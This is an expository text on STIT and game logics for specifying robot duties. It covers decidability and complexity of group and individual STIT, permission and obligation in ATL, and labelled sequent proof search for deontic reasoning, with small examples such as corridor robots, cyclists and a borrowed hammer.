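Boudou and Lorini proved that a formula of their temporal group STIT language is satisfiable in a discrete branching-time model exactly when it is satisfiable in a nondeterministic concurrent game structure. In the game structure, which is a graph rather than a tree of moments, a trace takes the place of a history. A trace is an infinite sequence of states and joint actions. [J]φ is true on a trace if φ is true on every trace that starts from the same state with the same first actions by J's members.

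The translation from tree to graph turns each moment into a state and each choice cell into an action. A joint action leads from m to m′ if some history lies in all the chosen cells at m and has m′ as its next moment.

The construction first unfolds the graph into a tree. Each finite path of states and joint actions becomes a separate moment, so a loop turns into an endless branch. Two histories lie in the same choice cell for a group J if J's members take the same actions at the next step.

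The unfolding has to record the joint actions as well as the states. The published proof allows the second construction to start from any tree-shaped graph, including one where several joint actions lead to the same state. The corridor with only "jam" and "clear" is a counterexample. Its single "clear" branch would belong to both a's choice to go and its choice to wait, so a's two choice cells would overlap. Unfolding the corridor first gives three "clear" moments, one for each joint action that leads there, and restores the result.

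Time has to be discrete because a joint action leads to a next state, and on a continuous timeline no moment comes immediately after another. But a finite graph can describe endless behaviour. Describing a robot that patrols between two rooms forever takes two states in a graph but infinitely many moments in a tree.

The game structures have to be nondeterministic because Horty's group STIT allows a joint action of all agents to have more than one outcome, as *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) notes. A deterministic structure would make Xp → [all agents]Xp valid for every elementary statement p, which is wrong if a robot may slip on a wet floor whatever anyone chooses.

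Standard ATL requires deterministic structures, so modellers add an agent called "nature" whose choices represent chance. This can change what the other agents ought to do. In Nikolai's coin game, heads earned one rouble more than tails whatever Dolokhov did. Suppose chance, instead of Dolokhov, places the second coin. If the model treats chance as nondeterminism, neither of Nikolai's actions dominates, because the worst result of heads is below the best result of tails. If nature is an agent, its two choices become background states, and Nikolai ought to show heads because it earns more in each. A designer who adds nature to fit a model checker should recompute the obligations.

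### Checking systems that change

Game logics are well ahead of STIT logics in software. *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics* (Galimullin, Gladyshev et al., 2026) lists four model checkers (MCMAS, MCK, STV and VITAMIN) and reports applications to autonomous submarines, vehicles and manufacturing robots.

Galimullin and colleagues also point out that current logics of strategic ability are limited to evaluating a fixed model. In their example, Anna and Brita use a smart contract to swap assets. The designers want Anna to be able to ensure that, whenever both have deposited their assets, the swap eventually happens. If an upgrade lets either party reject the swap, Anna loses this power. They propose operators for such upgrades, so that a single formula could express what will be true after a change, and a program could search for a change that repairs a faulty system.

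The example also shows that a formula about ability can miss the designer's intention. If Anna can refuse to deposit, she can keep the condition true by never depositing, and no swap takes place. The designer should therefore evaluate the formula at a state where both assets are already in the contract.

### Adding norms to game logics

An ATL formula may be true because an agent has a strategy that it ought not to use. Galimullin and colleagues describe the usual remedy: divide each agent's actions into permitted and prohibited ones, remove the prohibited ones, and evaluate formulas in the updated model. In the corridor, a rule might prohibit a from waiting and b from going. Exactly one robot then gets through on every remaining path.

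Omitting prohibited actions from the model tests whether the rules work if everyone obeys them, but the model then cannot represent what an agent ought to do after a violation. For example, it cannot represent the courier robot's duty to notify the customer after skipping a delivery, because it no longer contains skipped deliveries.

*Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) keeps prohibited actions in the model and labels the permitted ones. Suppose a factory may discharge any amount of a pollutant as long as the fish in the river survive. The fish die if the total exceeds 100 grams a day, and a factory upstream may discharge up to 60. Discharging up to 40 grams ensures that the fish survive, while discharging up to 100 leaves their survival possible. The regulation does not specify whether the factory must ensure their survival or only leave it possible.

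Shi distinguishes four kinds of permission and translates each into STIT and ATL. In the STIT column below, d means that a's present action is permitted. In the ATL column, it means that a's last action was permitted.

| Permission | STIT | ATL |
|---|---|---|
| some permitted action leaves φ possible | ◇(d ∧ ¬[a]X¬φ) | ⟨⟨all⟩⟩X(d ∧ φ) |
| some permitted action ensures φ | ◇(d ∧ [a]Xφ) | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X(d ∧ φ) |
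| every action that ensures φ is permitted | □([a]Xφ → d) | ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩X(φ ∧ ¬d) |
| every action that leaves φ possible is permitted | □(¬[a]X¬φ → d) | ¬⟨⟨all⟩⟩X(φ ∧ ¬d) |

The top row gives Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's definition of permission, and the next row gives the stronger reading that a designer may want instead. The last two rows do not prohibit anything, because a regulator who permits every amount satisfies both. Shi nevertheless reads the third row as prohibiting the factory from exceeding 40 grams. That limit requires the converse, □(d → [a]Xφ), which means that every permitted action ensures the fish's survival.

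This converse is an obligation. If the permitted actions are the undominated ones, it is equivalent to ⊙[a]Xφ, and ATL can express it as ¬⟨⟨all⟩⟩X(d ∧ ¬φ). This formula means that no joint action leads to a state where a has just acted permissibly and φ is false. A designer can therefore compute the undominated actions, label them and check a one-step duty with an ATL model checker.

ATL needs these labels in its states because it cannot describe actions directly. Shi replaces each state with one copy for every set of agents that might have acted permissibly, so ten robots produce up to 1,024 copies of each state. Labels for individual robots are not enough for group duties. In the original corridor, the checker needs a separate label for the pair's undominated joint actions, or it will miss the pair's breach when both robots go.

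## Which STIT logics are decidable, and at what cost

Before giving several robots a list of duties, a designer will want to know whether the list is consistent, that is, whether the formula expressing it is satisfiable. A logic is decidable if a single program can determine this for every formula in its language, always stopping with the right answer. Whether a STIT logic is decidable depends mainly on which groups of agents its language can describe.

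The complexity of a decidable logic describes how the time or memory needed to decide its hardest formulas grows with their length n. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in a number of steps polynomial in n, and in PSPACE if a program can solve it using polynomial memory. EXPTIME allows roughly 2ⁿ steps, and 2EXPTIME roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. NEXPTIME is like NP but allows exponentially many steps for the check. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

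Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, determined the computational complexity of individual STIT without temporal operators. The table lists their results alongside those for other STIT logics and three logics of games. One of these game logics, ATL*, extends ATL by allowing any combination of temporal operators after ⟨⟨J⟩⟩.

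| Language | Agents | Satisfiability | Proved or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual STIT without time | 1 | NP-complete | Balbiani and colleagues |
| Individual STIT without time | 2 or more | NEXPTIME-complete | Balbiani and colleagues |
| Individual STIT with "next" | 2 or more | NEXPTIME-complete | Boudou and Lorini |
| Individual STIT with "next" and "until" | 2 or more | 2EXPTIME-complete | Boudou and Lorini |
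| Group STIT without time | 3 or more | undecidable | Herzig and Schwarzentruber |
| Group STIT with "next" and "until" | 3 or more | undecidable | Boudou and Lorini |
| Coalition logic | several | PSPACE-complete | Herzig and Schwarzentruber |
| ATL | several | EXPTIME-complete | Herzig and Schwarzentruber |
| ATL* | several | 2EXPTIME-complete | Herzig and Schwarzentruber |

Coalition logic has lower computational complexity than individual STIT with two agents, even though it has an operator for every coalition. Each of these operators combines ◇, [J] and X into one. Herzig and Schwarzentruber describe the logic CL*, which combines only ◇ and [J], keeps X separate, and is no more complex than coalition logic. STIT logics become harder to decide when [J] can appear without ◇.

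### Individual agents

Ming Xu found a complete set of axioms for individual STIT without time, meaning that every valid formula follows from them. For agents 1 to n, they are:

- the axioms of the modal logic S5 for □ and for each [i]. For □, these are □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), □φ → φ, □φ → □□φ and ¬□φ → □¬□φ.
- □φ → [i]φ. Every agent ensures whatever is settled.
- (◇[1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇[n]φₙ) → ◇([1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ [n]φₙ). If each agent can ensure something, all of them can do so at once.

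There are two rules of inference: from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ; and from φ, infer □φ. The last axiom expresses independence.

Balbiani and colleagues replaced the independence axiom with a simpler one. Let ⟨i⟩φ abbreviate ¬[i]¬φ, which means that i's present choice leaves φ possible. For two agents, the new axiom is:

◇φ → ⟨b⟩⟨a⟩φ

Suppose, for example, that both robots in the corridor go (h1). Two steps lead from there to the history on which both wait (h4). The first keeps b's choice and changes a's, which gives h3, and the second keeps a's new choice and changes b's. Since two such steps reach every history, □φ is equivalent to [b][a]φ. A language with at least two agents therefore doesn't need □ as a separate symbol.

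In the corridor's table, [a]φ is true when φ is true throughout the present row, and [b]φ is true when φ is true throughout the present column. Two-agent STIT is the same logic as S5 × S5, which logicians had already studied as the logic of such grids. Maarten Marx had proved that the satisfiability problem for S5 × S5 is NEXPTIME-complete, so the problem for two-agent STIT is too.

For more agents, Balbiani and colleagues prove the upper bound by shrinking models. They take any model that satisfies a formula and merge the histories that agree on every part of the formula. A formula of length n has at most n parts, so at most 2ⁿ merged histories remain. Two of them lie in the same choice cell of agent i if they agree on every part that begins with [i]. Merging preserves independence and the truth value of each part. A program therefore only has to consider models with up to 2ⁿ histories,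 which is about a million for n = 20 and a trillion for n = 40. With a single agent, models of size quadratic in n are enough, which lowers the complexity to NP.

The same complexity results hold for the deliberative stit, but they require a separate proof. The definition of [i dstit: φ] as [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ contains φ twice, so unpacking ten nested operators can produce 1,024 copies of the innermost statement. Balbiani and colleagues instead represent each part ψ of the formula by a new elementary statement p_ψ and add a clause that makes p_ψ equivalent to ψ on every history. The formula then grows only polynomially. This renaming also helps explain why some small fragments of group STIT are undecidable.

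### Why group STIT is undecidable from three agents

Suppose that robots a, b and c each have two actions, and that every joint action has exactly one outcome. The eight outcomes can be drawn as the corners of a cube, with one direction for each robot. Fixing a's action leaves the four corners of a face, and fixing the actions of both a and b leaves the two ends of an edge. Individual STIT has operators for faces and for the whole cube. Group STIT also has operators for edges, and these make it undecidable. The proof by Herzig and Schwarzentruber has five steps:

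1. They first eliminate most of the groups. For any groups J₁ and J₂, [J₁ ∩ J₂]φ is equivalent to [J₁][J₂]φ. For instance, [a]φ is equivalent to [{a,b}][{a,c}]φ. To see this, take two outcomes w and w′ in which a acts the same way. By independence, there is an outcome u in which a acts as in both, b acts as in w, and c acts as in w′. A step that fixes a and b leads from w to u, and one that fixes a and c leads from u to w′. By repeating this, we can write every operator except the one for all agents using only groups that lack exactly one agent.
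2. They then turn to the product logic S5ⁿ. A model consists of points (x₁, …, xₙ) and includes every combination of the available coordinates. □ᵢφ is true at a point if φ is true at all points that differ from it at most in coordinate i. Logicians already knew that satisfiability in S5ⁿ is undecidable when n is at least 3.
3. The translation replaces □ᵢ with the stit operator for everyone except i. Both vary one coordinate and keep the others fixed.
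4. Any product model that satisfies the original formula yields a STIT model that satisfies the translation. Let the coordinate xᵢ be agent i's action. Independence holds because every combination of coordinates is present.
5. Conversely, take a STIT model of the translation in which every joint action has one outcome, and label each outcome with its list of individual actions. Independence guarantees at least one outcome for each list, and the assumption guarantees at most one. The outcomes therefore form a complete product model.

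A joint action may have several outcomes. Herzig and Schwarzentruber handle this by adding a clause to the translation that makes each elementary statement p in the formula equivalent to [all agents]p on every history. Outcomes of the same joint action then agree on all these statements, so they can safely be merged. A program that decided satisfiability for group STIT would therefore also decide it for S5ⁿ, which no program can do.

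*Fixing group STIT* (LIRa Seminar, 2023), a set of lecture slides, says the product logic is undecidable because it can encode tiling problems. A tiling problem is to determine whether copies of a few given square tiles with coloured edges can cover an infinite plane so that adjacent edges match in colour. No program can determine this for every set of tiles.

Individual STIT with three agents remains decidable, although S5³ is not. With two agents, fixing one coordinate is the same as varying the other, but with three, fixing one agent's action lets the other two coordinates vary together. Individual STIT can therefore never vary just one. If we add operators for pairs, the merging argument fails, because the pairs' merged choices may not split into separate actions by a, b and c.

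Group STIT with three or more agents also has no finite axiomatization, meaning that no finite list of axiom schemas, together with the two usual rules, yields all its valid formulas. If such a list existed, deleting the operator for all agents from it would give a finite list for S5ⁿ, but logicians had already shown that S5ⁿ has none. This defect is separate from undecidability, since a logic can have finitely many axioms and still be undecidable.

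The undecidability threshold is three agents, so a fleet of three robots already reaches it. Khaitovich writes "at least 3 agents", and Boudou and Lorini write the equivalent "more than two". In *STIT is dangerously undecidable*, Schwarzentruber and Semmling (2014) write "greater than three", which would leave the case of exactly three agents open, but the theorem they cite covers that case.

### Pairs are enough, and time does not help

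Boudou and Lorini note that the logic remains undecidable even if no group has more than two members. With three agents, each group that lacks one agent is a pair, so the translation of □ᵢ needs no larger group. The added clause mentions all three agents, but there is a way to do without it.

Suppose a joint action of a, b and c has k possible outcomes. We can have each robot also choose a number from 0 to k − 1, and use the remainder when the sum is divided by k to select the outcome. Whatever numbers two robots choose, the third can still select any of the k outcomes. All statements about single robots and pairs therefore keep their truth values, although the three robots together now determine the outcome. With infinitely many outcomes, the robots can choose integers and add them. Rong and Ding use a similar device to construct their models.

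Adding temporal operators cannot restore decidability either, because a program that decides the larger language would also decide the smaller one. Boudou and Lorini's proof first replaces each elementary statement p with Xp ("p holds at the next moment"), because choices in their logic affect only later moments. Given a model without time, one can attach a separate next moment to every history and make p true there exactly when p was true on that history in the original model. The translated formula then has a model exactly when the original formula does.

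### Individual agents over time

A STIT logic that describes only individual choices can include time and remain decidable. According to Boudou and Lorini, adding "next" to individual STIT leaves it NEXPTIME-complete, a result they credit to Schwarzentruber. Adding "until" requires more computation, because a program has to check that promised events eventually happen on infinite histories.

Their own proof uses a tree automaton, a machine with finitely many states that processes an infinite tree from the root downwards. It accepts a tree if its states along every branch meet a given condition. The proof turns the question of whether a formula has a model into the question of whether such a machine accepts any tree:

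1. They describe each history at a moment by the set of parts of the formula that are true on it. The description must be locally consistent. For example, if it contains φ U ψ, it must contain either ψ, or both φ and X(φ U ψ). The number of possible descriptions is exponential in the length of the formula.
2. They represent a moment by a collection of these descriptions, divided into choice cells for each agent. Descriptions in the same cell of agent i must agree on every formula that begins with [i]. If [i]φ is missing from one of them, some description in that cell must lack φ. The cells must also satisfy independence. The number of such collections is double exponential.
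3. They arrange the collections in an infinite tree. If a description contains Xφ, the next description along the history must contain φ. If it contains φ U ψ, some description from that point on must contain ψ.
4. They build the automaton from three parts. One checks that the tree has branches exactly where the collections require them. Another follows one designated history from each point and records which "until" promises are still open. The third checks that every other branch is also compatible with a history that keeps its promises.

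The automaton has a double exponential number of states, s, and its acceptance condition consists of an exponential number of pairs, p. An algorithm by Emerson and Jutla takes (s·p)ᴼ⁽ᵖ⁾ steps to determine whether such an automaton accepts any tree, which is still double exponential in the length of the formula. No general method can do essentially better, because individual STIT with time contains CTL*, a standard logic of branching time that is 2EXPTIME-hard. A designer who already needs CTL* can therefore add individual agency without moving to a higher worst-case complexity class.

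The method requires discrete time. Lorini gave complete axioms for a temporal logic without that restriction, with operators for the past, the future, each agent and the group of all agents.

The most recent result in this line also includes obligations. In October 2025, Rong and Ding proved that their logic, with "next", "until", individual oughts and an operator for all agents together, has a complete set of axioms and is decidable. Four of the axioms govern the ought operator:

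- □φ → O_aφ. Whatever is settled is also obligatory, in the empty sense.
- O_aφ → ¬O_a¬φ. An agent's duties never contradict each other.
- O_aφ → O_a[a]φ. An agent's duties concern what it ensures.
- O_aφ → □O_aφ. Present duties do not depend on present choices.

None of the axioms links oughts with time, so the logic has no rule about when a duty persists. A program that tests a specification for consistency will therefore not report an inconsistency if a robot's duty disappears from one day to the next. The designer has to write any such rule into the specification.

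Rong and Ding prove decidability by merging points that satisfy the same parts of the formula and have the same kinds of alternatives, which leaves at most a double exponential number of points. Searching all models of that size takes double exponential memory, an upper bound they call very rough. They believe automata would show the problem to be 2EXPTIME-complete, but they have not proved this.

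With two agents, their operators cover every group, so group STIT is decidable. Three is therefore the smallest number of agents for which it is undecidable.

In a full tree, every infinite path is a history, whereas Rong and Ding's models can leave some paths out. Suppose a specification requires a robot to leave a room eventually, but allows it, on each day it is still there, to stay until the next. A full tree contains the path on which the robot stays forever, so the two requirements contradict each other. Rong and Ding's models can omit that path and still include those on which the robot leaves on day 1, day 2 and so on, so their test would accept the specification.

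### Decidable ways to describe groups

Schwarzentruber and Semmling looked for decidable fragments of group STIT. In all their fragments, [J] applies only to statements without further operators. Formulas may combine these stit statements and place ◇ in front of them, as in "the pair can ensure that exactly one robot gets through". The fragments have no temporal operators and describe outcomes directly. They differ in where they allow negation.

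| Fragment | "Not" before ◇ | "Not" between ◇ and [J] | Fixed number of agents | Any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dfSTIT | yes | no | NP-complete | in NEXPTIME |
| dfSTIT2 | no | yes | NP-complete | in Σ₃ |
| boolSTIT | yes | yes | undecidable from three | undecidable |

In the last column, the number of agents can grow with the formula. The two decidable fragments are then both NP-hard and co-NP-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as finding a solution to a propositional formula and as proving that none exists. Σ₃ is a class above NP and within PSPACE.

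The corridor shows what each fragment can express:

- dfSTIT includes ◇[{a,b}]one ∧ ¬◇[a]one, which means that the pair can ensure that exactly one robot gets through, but a alone cannot.
- dfSTIT2 includes ◇([{a,b}]one ∧ ¬[a]one), which means that the pair might ensure this without a ensuring it alone.
- boolSTIT includes □([a]open ∨ [a]¬open), which means that a determines whether a door is open whatever it chooses. Written with ◇, the formula is ¬◇(¬[a]open ∧ ¬[a]¬open), which has "not" in both places.

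The renaming trick explains why allowing both kinds of negation makes the language undecidable. If we name every part of a group STIT formula, the clauses that define the names have the form □(p ↔ [J]q). Expressing this equivalence on every history requires both kinds of negation, but no deeper nesting. All of group STIT can therefore be translated into boolSTIT, which is already undecidable with three agents. A designer could easily introduce both kinds of negation by accident, since "a alone decides whether the door is open" is a natural requirement. No program can decide every formula of this kind, although some are easy to decide.

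For practical work, Schwarzentruber and Semmling suggest SAT solvers, programs that search for solutions to propositional formulas, for the NP-complete fragments. Their results are for deterministic STIT, in which each joint action has one outcome. To cover chance, they add an agent for nature, but the published translation also adds nature to every group in the formula. This can't be right, because the group of all agents would then control chance, making [all agents]φ equivalent to φ. The translation works if it leaves the formula unchanged, so that nature belongs to none of its groups.

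**Limiting which groups exist.** Herzig and Schwarzentruber report that satisfiability is NP-complete if the groups form a chain in which each contains the one before. For example, a specification for a convoy would qualify if it mentioned only the leader, the first two robots, the first three and so on. They also conjecture that satisfiability is undecidable if the language has three groups such that the groups and their three pairwise intersections are all different. If no three groups meet that condition but some two groups have an intersection different from both, they conjecture that satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete.

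If the conjecture holds, the language for robots in a line that cooperate only with their neighbours is decidable with three robots, where the pairs are {a,b} and {b,c}. Adding a fourth robot, and with it the pair {c,d}, would make the language undecidable, because the intersections of the pairs would then be {b}, {c} and the empty group.

**Limiting the number of actions.** If every agent has at most a fixed number of actions, a designer can translate group STIT into a logic of agreement on elementary statements. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* proves that satisfiability in that logic is in NEXPTIME. The proof replaces each operator with a list of cases, one for each combination of truth values of the statements that record the actions. If the number of action statements in each operator is also bounded, satisfiability in the target logic is NP-complete. Three robots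 with four commands each need 12 action statements, so an operator for all three has 4,096 cases, of which only 64 are real joint actions. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) builds a similar limit into individual STIT.

This option suits robots well because they usually have a known list of commands. However, a specification that fails the test under this limit may be satisfiable for robots with more commands.

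XSTIT, which Broersen developed, changes what a group's choice is. It combines [J] and X into a single operator, "J ensures that φ is true next". A larger group must be at least as powerful as any group within it, but its choice need not be the intersection of its members' choices, so the first step of the undecidability proof fails. Schwarzentruber and Semmling report that Gillman Payette proved a version of XSTIT decidable. The drawback is that a model may give two robots a joint power that their individual actions do not explain. This is a serious loss for a designer who wants to derive what a team does from its members' commands.

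Khaitovich keeps the intersection but recognizes only active groups, which amounts to removing points from a product model. This breaks the links between dimensions that make the full product logic complex. Khaitovich sketches a proof that the resulting logic has finitely many axioms and is decidable. One of the published axioms fails for inactive groups, so the proof needs a corrected set of axioms before anyone builds software on it.

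According to the LIRa Seminar slides, ordinary STIT formulas can express every condition on group STIT models except the condition that a group's choice is exactly the intersection of its members' choices. The slides propose an "elsewhere" operator, which refers to all points other than the present one. With it, group STIT has a finite set of axioms, although one inference rule is unorthodox. Decidability remains a problem because the enlarged language still contains all of group STIT.

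### Adding the dominance ought

Murakami's *Utilitarian deontic logic* (2004) proves that the dominance ought is decidable in a language with several individual agents and no temporal operators, and provides a complete set of axioms. The proof also shows that several of the rankings Horty considered have the same valid formulas in this language. The choice among them matters only in a particular model, where it determines which actions are undominated, so a designer who chooses the wrong ranking will not discover the mistake by testing formulas for consistency.

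The result does not extend to groups. A language with [G] and ⊙[G] for every group contains group STIT, so it is undecidable with three or more agents. A designer can find the conflict over robot c in the crate example by calculating the duties in that model, but no program can find all conflicts of this kind from the specifications alone.

### What undecidability prevents

With three or more agents, no program can test every group STIT specification for consistency. Nor can any program always determine whether one specification implies another, because that is also a satisfiability problem. A designer therefore cannot rely on software to find every redundant rule in a list or to confirm that two versions of a list are equivalent.

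A partial test for consistency is still possible when a specification has no temporal operators. The conditions on a single moment in group STIT can all be written in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", so a complete first-order theorem prover will eventually find a contradiction if the specification is inconsistent. A second program can search for a finite model by trying larger and larger sizes. If the two run side by side, one of them will stop unless the specification has only infinite models.

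Schwarzentruber and Semmling cite a satisfiable formula by Ágnes Kurucz that uses only four elementary statements but has no finite model in the product logic. In group STIT without time, a formula of this kind requires some agent to have infinitely many actions, so it is useless as a specification for robots with finite lists of commands. A designer who knows the lengths of those lists can use the decidable logic with a fixed number of actions to check whether the robots can satisfy a specification.

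Model checking in a finite model is decidable even when the logic is not. For formulas without time, a program can start with the formula's smallest parts and determine on which histories each one is true. The three robots with two actions each have eight joint actions, but to check whether a and c together ensure that a crate moves, the program only has to hold their actions fixed and look at the outcomes for b's two actions. The number of steps grows polynomially with the sizes of the formula and the model.

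Boudou and Lorini left the complexity of model checking for temporal STIT to future work, but the usual method for CTL* also works on their game structures. Whether [J]φ is true depends only on the present state and the present actions of J's members. A program can therefore start with the innermost stit formulas, label each state and joint action with their truth values, and work outwards. Each round checks an ordinary linear temporal logic (LTL) formula, which takes polynomial memory. Model checking is therefore in PSPACE, even with operators for every group.

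These complexity results assume that the model lists every state and joint action. This list grows exponentially with the number of robots, so engineers often describe a system with a short program instead. Boudou and Lorini cite results showing that ATL model checking takes polynomial time on an explicit game structure but is EXPTIME-complete when the input is such a compact description.

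## Automated proof of what agents are obliged to do

If a designer has a list of duties but nobody has built the robots yet, there is no system to check, but a program can still work out what follows from the list. Whether a formula follows is decidable for individual agents at a single moment, but trying every model up to an exponential size would be impractical. In *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, Tim Lyon and Kees van Berkel describe a more informative method, which returns a proof if the formula is valid and a model in which it is false if not.

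### Sequents with labels

The method uses sequents, which Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s. A sequent A ⇒ B has a list of formulas on each side, and means that if every formula on the left is true, at least one on the right is true. Gentzen showed that proofs in his system can be built using only parts of the formula being proved, so a program searching for a proof never has to guess a lemma.

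Plain sequents are too simple for many logics of possibility and agency, so Lyon and van Berkel add labels such as w, u and v, which stand for histories through the moment. The left side of a sequent records which histories share a choice cell and which are ideal for each agent. The right side contains labelled formulas such as u: p, which means that p is true on u. *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (Lyon, 2021) introduced the rules and an earlier proof search for deontic STIT.

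Each rule comes from a truth condition or from a condition on models. These are the ones that matter most for obligations:

| Condition on models | What the program does |
|---|---|
| every agent has an ideal history | adds a new label that is ideal for a |
| a cell with one ideal history is ideal throughout | if u is ideal for a and v is in the same cell of a, marks v as ideal for a |
| choices are independent | adds a new label in a's cell with u and in b's cell with v |
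| P[a]φ is true if φ is true on some history ideal for a | if P[a]φ is on the right and u is ideal for a, adds u: φ on the right |
| no statement is both true and false on a history | closes the branch if u: p and u: ¬p are both on the right |

### A proof about two robots

A written proof runs from simple sequents to the conclusion, but the program starts with the conclusion and applies the rules backwards. In effect, it tries to build a counterexample in which everything on the left of the sequent is true and everything on the right is false. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the steps in reverse order form a proof.

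Suppose p means that a gate is shut. Could robot a be obliged to ensure that it is shut while robot b is obliged to ensure that it is open? The formula ¬(⊙[a]p ∧ ⊙[b]¬p) rules this out. Moving the negations inwards gives P[a]¬p ∨ P[b]p. Leaving out labels that play no part, the search goes as follows:

1. It splits the "or", which puts w: P[a]¬p and w: P[b]p on the right.
2. It adds a history u that is ideal for a, and a history v that is ideal for b.
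3. By independence, it adds a history z that shares a's cell with u and b's cell with v.
4. Since ideal cells are ideal throughout, z is ideal for both robots.
5. The two permission formulas now add z: ¬p and z: p on the right.
6. These cannot both be false, so the branch closes.

The formula is therefore valid. Independence is essential to the proof, because without step 3 each robot could have its own ideal history and the search would find no contradiction.

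An "and" on the right of a sequent splits the search into two branches, both of which must close. The program never has to undo a step, because applying a rule backwards never turns a provable sequent into an unprovable one.

### A counter-model about two cyclists

The two cyclists, Jade and Kai, both ought to keep left. They collide exactly when one keeps left and the other keeps right. Does it follow that Jade ought to ensure that they do not collide?

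To make this conclusion false, the program adds a history u that is ideal for Jade but has a collision. Jade keeps left on all her ideal histories, so she keeps left on u, and the collision means that Kai keeps right. This is consistent because u need not be ideal for Kai. The program then adds a history v that is ideal for Kai, along with the histories that independence requires, until no rule can add anything more.

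Lyon and van Berkel call such a sequent stable. A counter-model can be read directly from it: the labels become histories, and the left side gives the cells and the ideal sets. An elementary statement p is true on a history if its negation is on the right with that label. In this example, the published algorithm would produce twelve histories: w, u, v and one for each of the nine ordered pairs of these. Four are enough:

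| | Kai keeps left | Kai keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Jade keeps left** | safe, ideal for both | collision, ideal for Jade only |
| **Jade keeps right** | collision, ideal for Kai only | safe, ideal for neither |

The top right box explains the negative answer, because there Jade does her duty and still collides with Kai.

Counter-models can also reveal a missing premise. Lyon and van Berkel's formula for the cyclists states that if there is no collision, both are on the same side, but it does not state the converse. A prover could not derive from this formula alone that two cyclists who both keep left avoid a collision. It would return a model in which they both keep left and collide, and the designer would see that the converse was missing.

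### Why a search can run forever

Consider the formula ◇[a]p ∨ ◇[b]q, which means that a can ensure p or b can ensure q. It is not valid, since it is false in a model with a single history on which p and q are both false. But a simple search never reaches that answer. To falsify the formula, it has to make [a]p and [b]q false on every history:

- For [a]p to be false on w, there must be a history u₁ in the same cell of a on which p is false.
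- For [b]q to be false on u₁, there must be a history u₂ in the same cell of b on which q is false.
- For [a]p to be false on u₂, there must be a history u₃ in the same cell of a on which p is false.

The search continues this way forever. Lyon and van Berkel note that the same formula can also keep Negri and Pavlović's earlier proof search for STIT from terminating.

To avoid expanding labels forever, the program keeps a tree of which label gave rise to which. Before expanding a label, it compares the label with its ancestors, except for the root. Here u₃ carries the same formulas as u₁ and is ideal for the same agents, so the program does not expand it. If the search ends in a counter-model, u₁ takes the place of u₃. A formula has finitely many parts, so the labels can carry only finitely many combinations of them, and every branch of the tree must eventually repeat one.

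The independence rule also creates labels, so it could start another endless chain. To prevent this, the program never applies the rule to labels it created. If such a label requires a further history in some agent's cell, the program attaches the new history to an older label in that cell.

### Duties, plans and conflicts

Lyon and van Berkel apply the search to three tasks. Their examples concern Yara, who has borrowed a hammer from Kai and promised to return it before noon. They write her duty as ⊙[y]n, where n stands for "Yara arrives before noon".

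The first task, duty checking, is to determine whether a further duty follows from the list. Yara can walk, and she would arrive before noon if she did, which gives □(f → n), with f for "Yara goes on foot". The search for a proof that she ought to walk fails and returns a model with four histories. On the only ideal history, she arrives before noon without walking, perhaps by bus. If walking is the only way to arrive before noon, the list contains □(n → f) instead, and the search finds a proof that she ought to walk. A duty to reach a goal therefore extends to a means only if the means is necessary.

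Compliance checking determines whether a planned choice is acceptable. Suppose Yara considers driving. The program searches for a proof that she ought not to take the car, finds none, and so the plan complies. Checking only that the plan is consistent with the list would not be enough, because Jade's duty to keep left is consistent with her keeping right, even though keeping right violates that duty.

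This test is only as reliable as its list of facts. Nothing in the example connects driving with arriving on time. If the road is closed and the list omits this, driving still passes. Adding facts can only make the test stricter, so leaving facts out can only make it too lenient.

The test can also wrongly pass a plan when the outcome is not entirely up to the agent. Suppose a courier robot ought to stay out of a school zone, but plans to guarantee delivery today, which it can do only by driving through the zone. The test checks for a duty to ensure that the parcel does not arrive today. The robot has no such duty, because the parcel might also arrive today by the permitted route if traffic is light. The plan therefore passes, although the robot can carry it out only by breaking the rule. To catch such plans, a designer can test for ⊙[a]¬[a]φ instead of ⊙[a]¬φ, where φ is the planned result.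 The stricter test passes a plan only if the list is consistent with some ideal choice guaranteeing φ.

The third task is joint fulfilment checking. In the example, Yara has also promised her friend Lisa to pick up a package, and she cannot keep both promises before noon. The program derives a contradiction from the two duties and this fact. The logic cannot rank the promises, so the contradiction does not show which one Yara should break. A designer should still run this check first, because every duty follows from an inconsistent list. The gate example is a joint fulfilment check for two agents.

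### Checking proofs in Athena

As Lyon and van Berkel recount, Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello made the first attempt to mechanize Horty's logic in 2005. They encoded its proof rules in Athena, which *The Athena Interactive Theorem Prover* describes as supporting proofs that resemble those on paper. Athena could verify a proof in the logic, but the encoding had no proof search guaranteed to terminate and produced no explanation when a proof attempt failed.

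The same three researchers set out the wider plan a year later. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, propose that a robot should act only if it can prove that the action is permissible. People would have to supply:

- an ethical code, and its translation into a formal logic
- general truths about time, events and actions
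- facts about the place where the robot works, such as the floor plan of a hospital

People would also decide the cases that the logic could not settle, so Bringsjord and colleagues wanted proofs in the style of human reasoning. They rejected resolution, a common method in automated provers, because few people can read its proofs.

A robot can pass every test and still fail the next time, which is a reason to prefer proof over testing. But a proof covers only the formal code and the listed facts. If one of those facts is wrong, for example because the floor plan is out of date, a correct proof can still permit a harmful action.

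The 2006 standard is also stricter than Lyon and van Berkel's compliance check. We cannot prove from the facts about Yara's promise either that she ought not to drive or that she may, so she would be free to drive under the compliance check but not under the 2006 standard. Requiring a proof of permission seems safer for a robot that controls life support, provided the robot also has a safe default, because doing nothing may itself be harmful.

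### Higher-order logic and the EU AI Act

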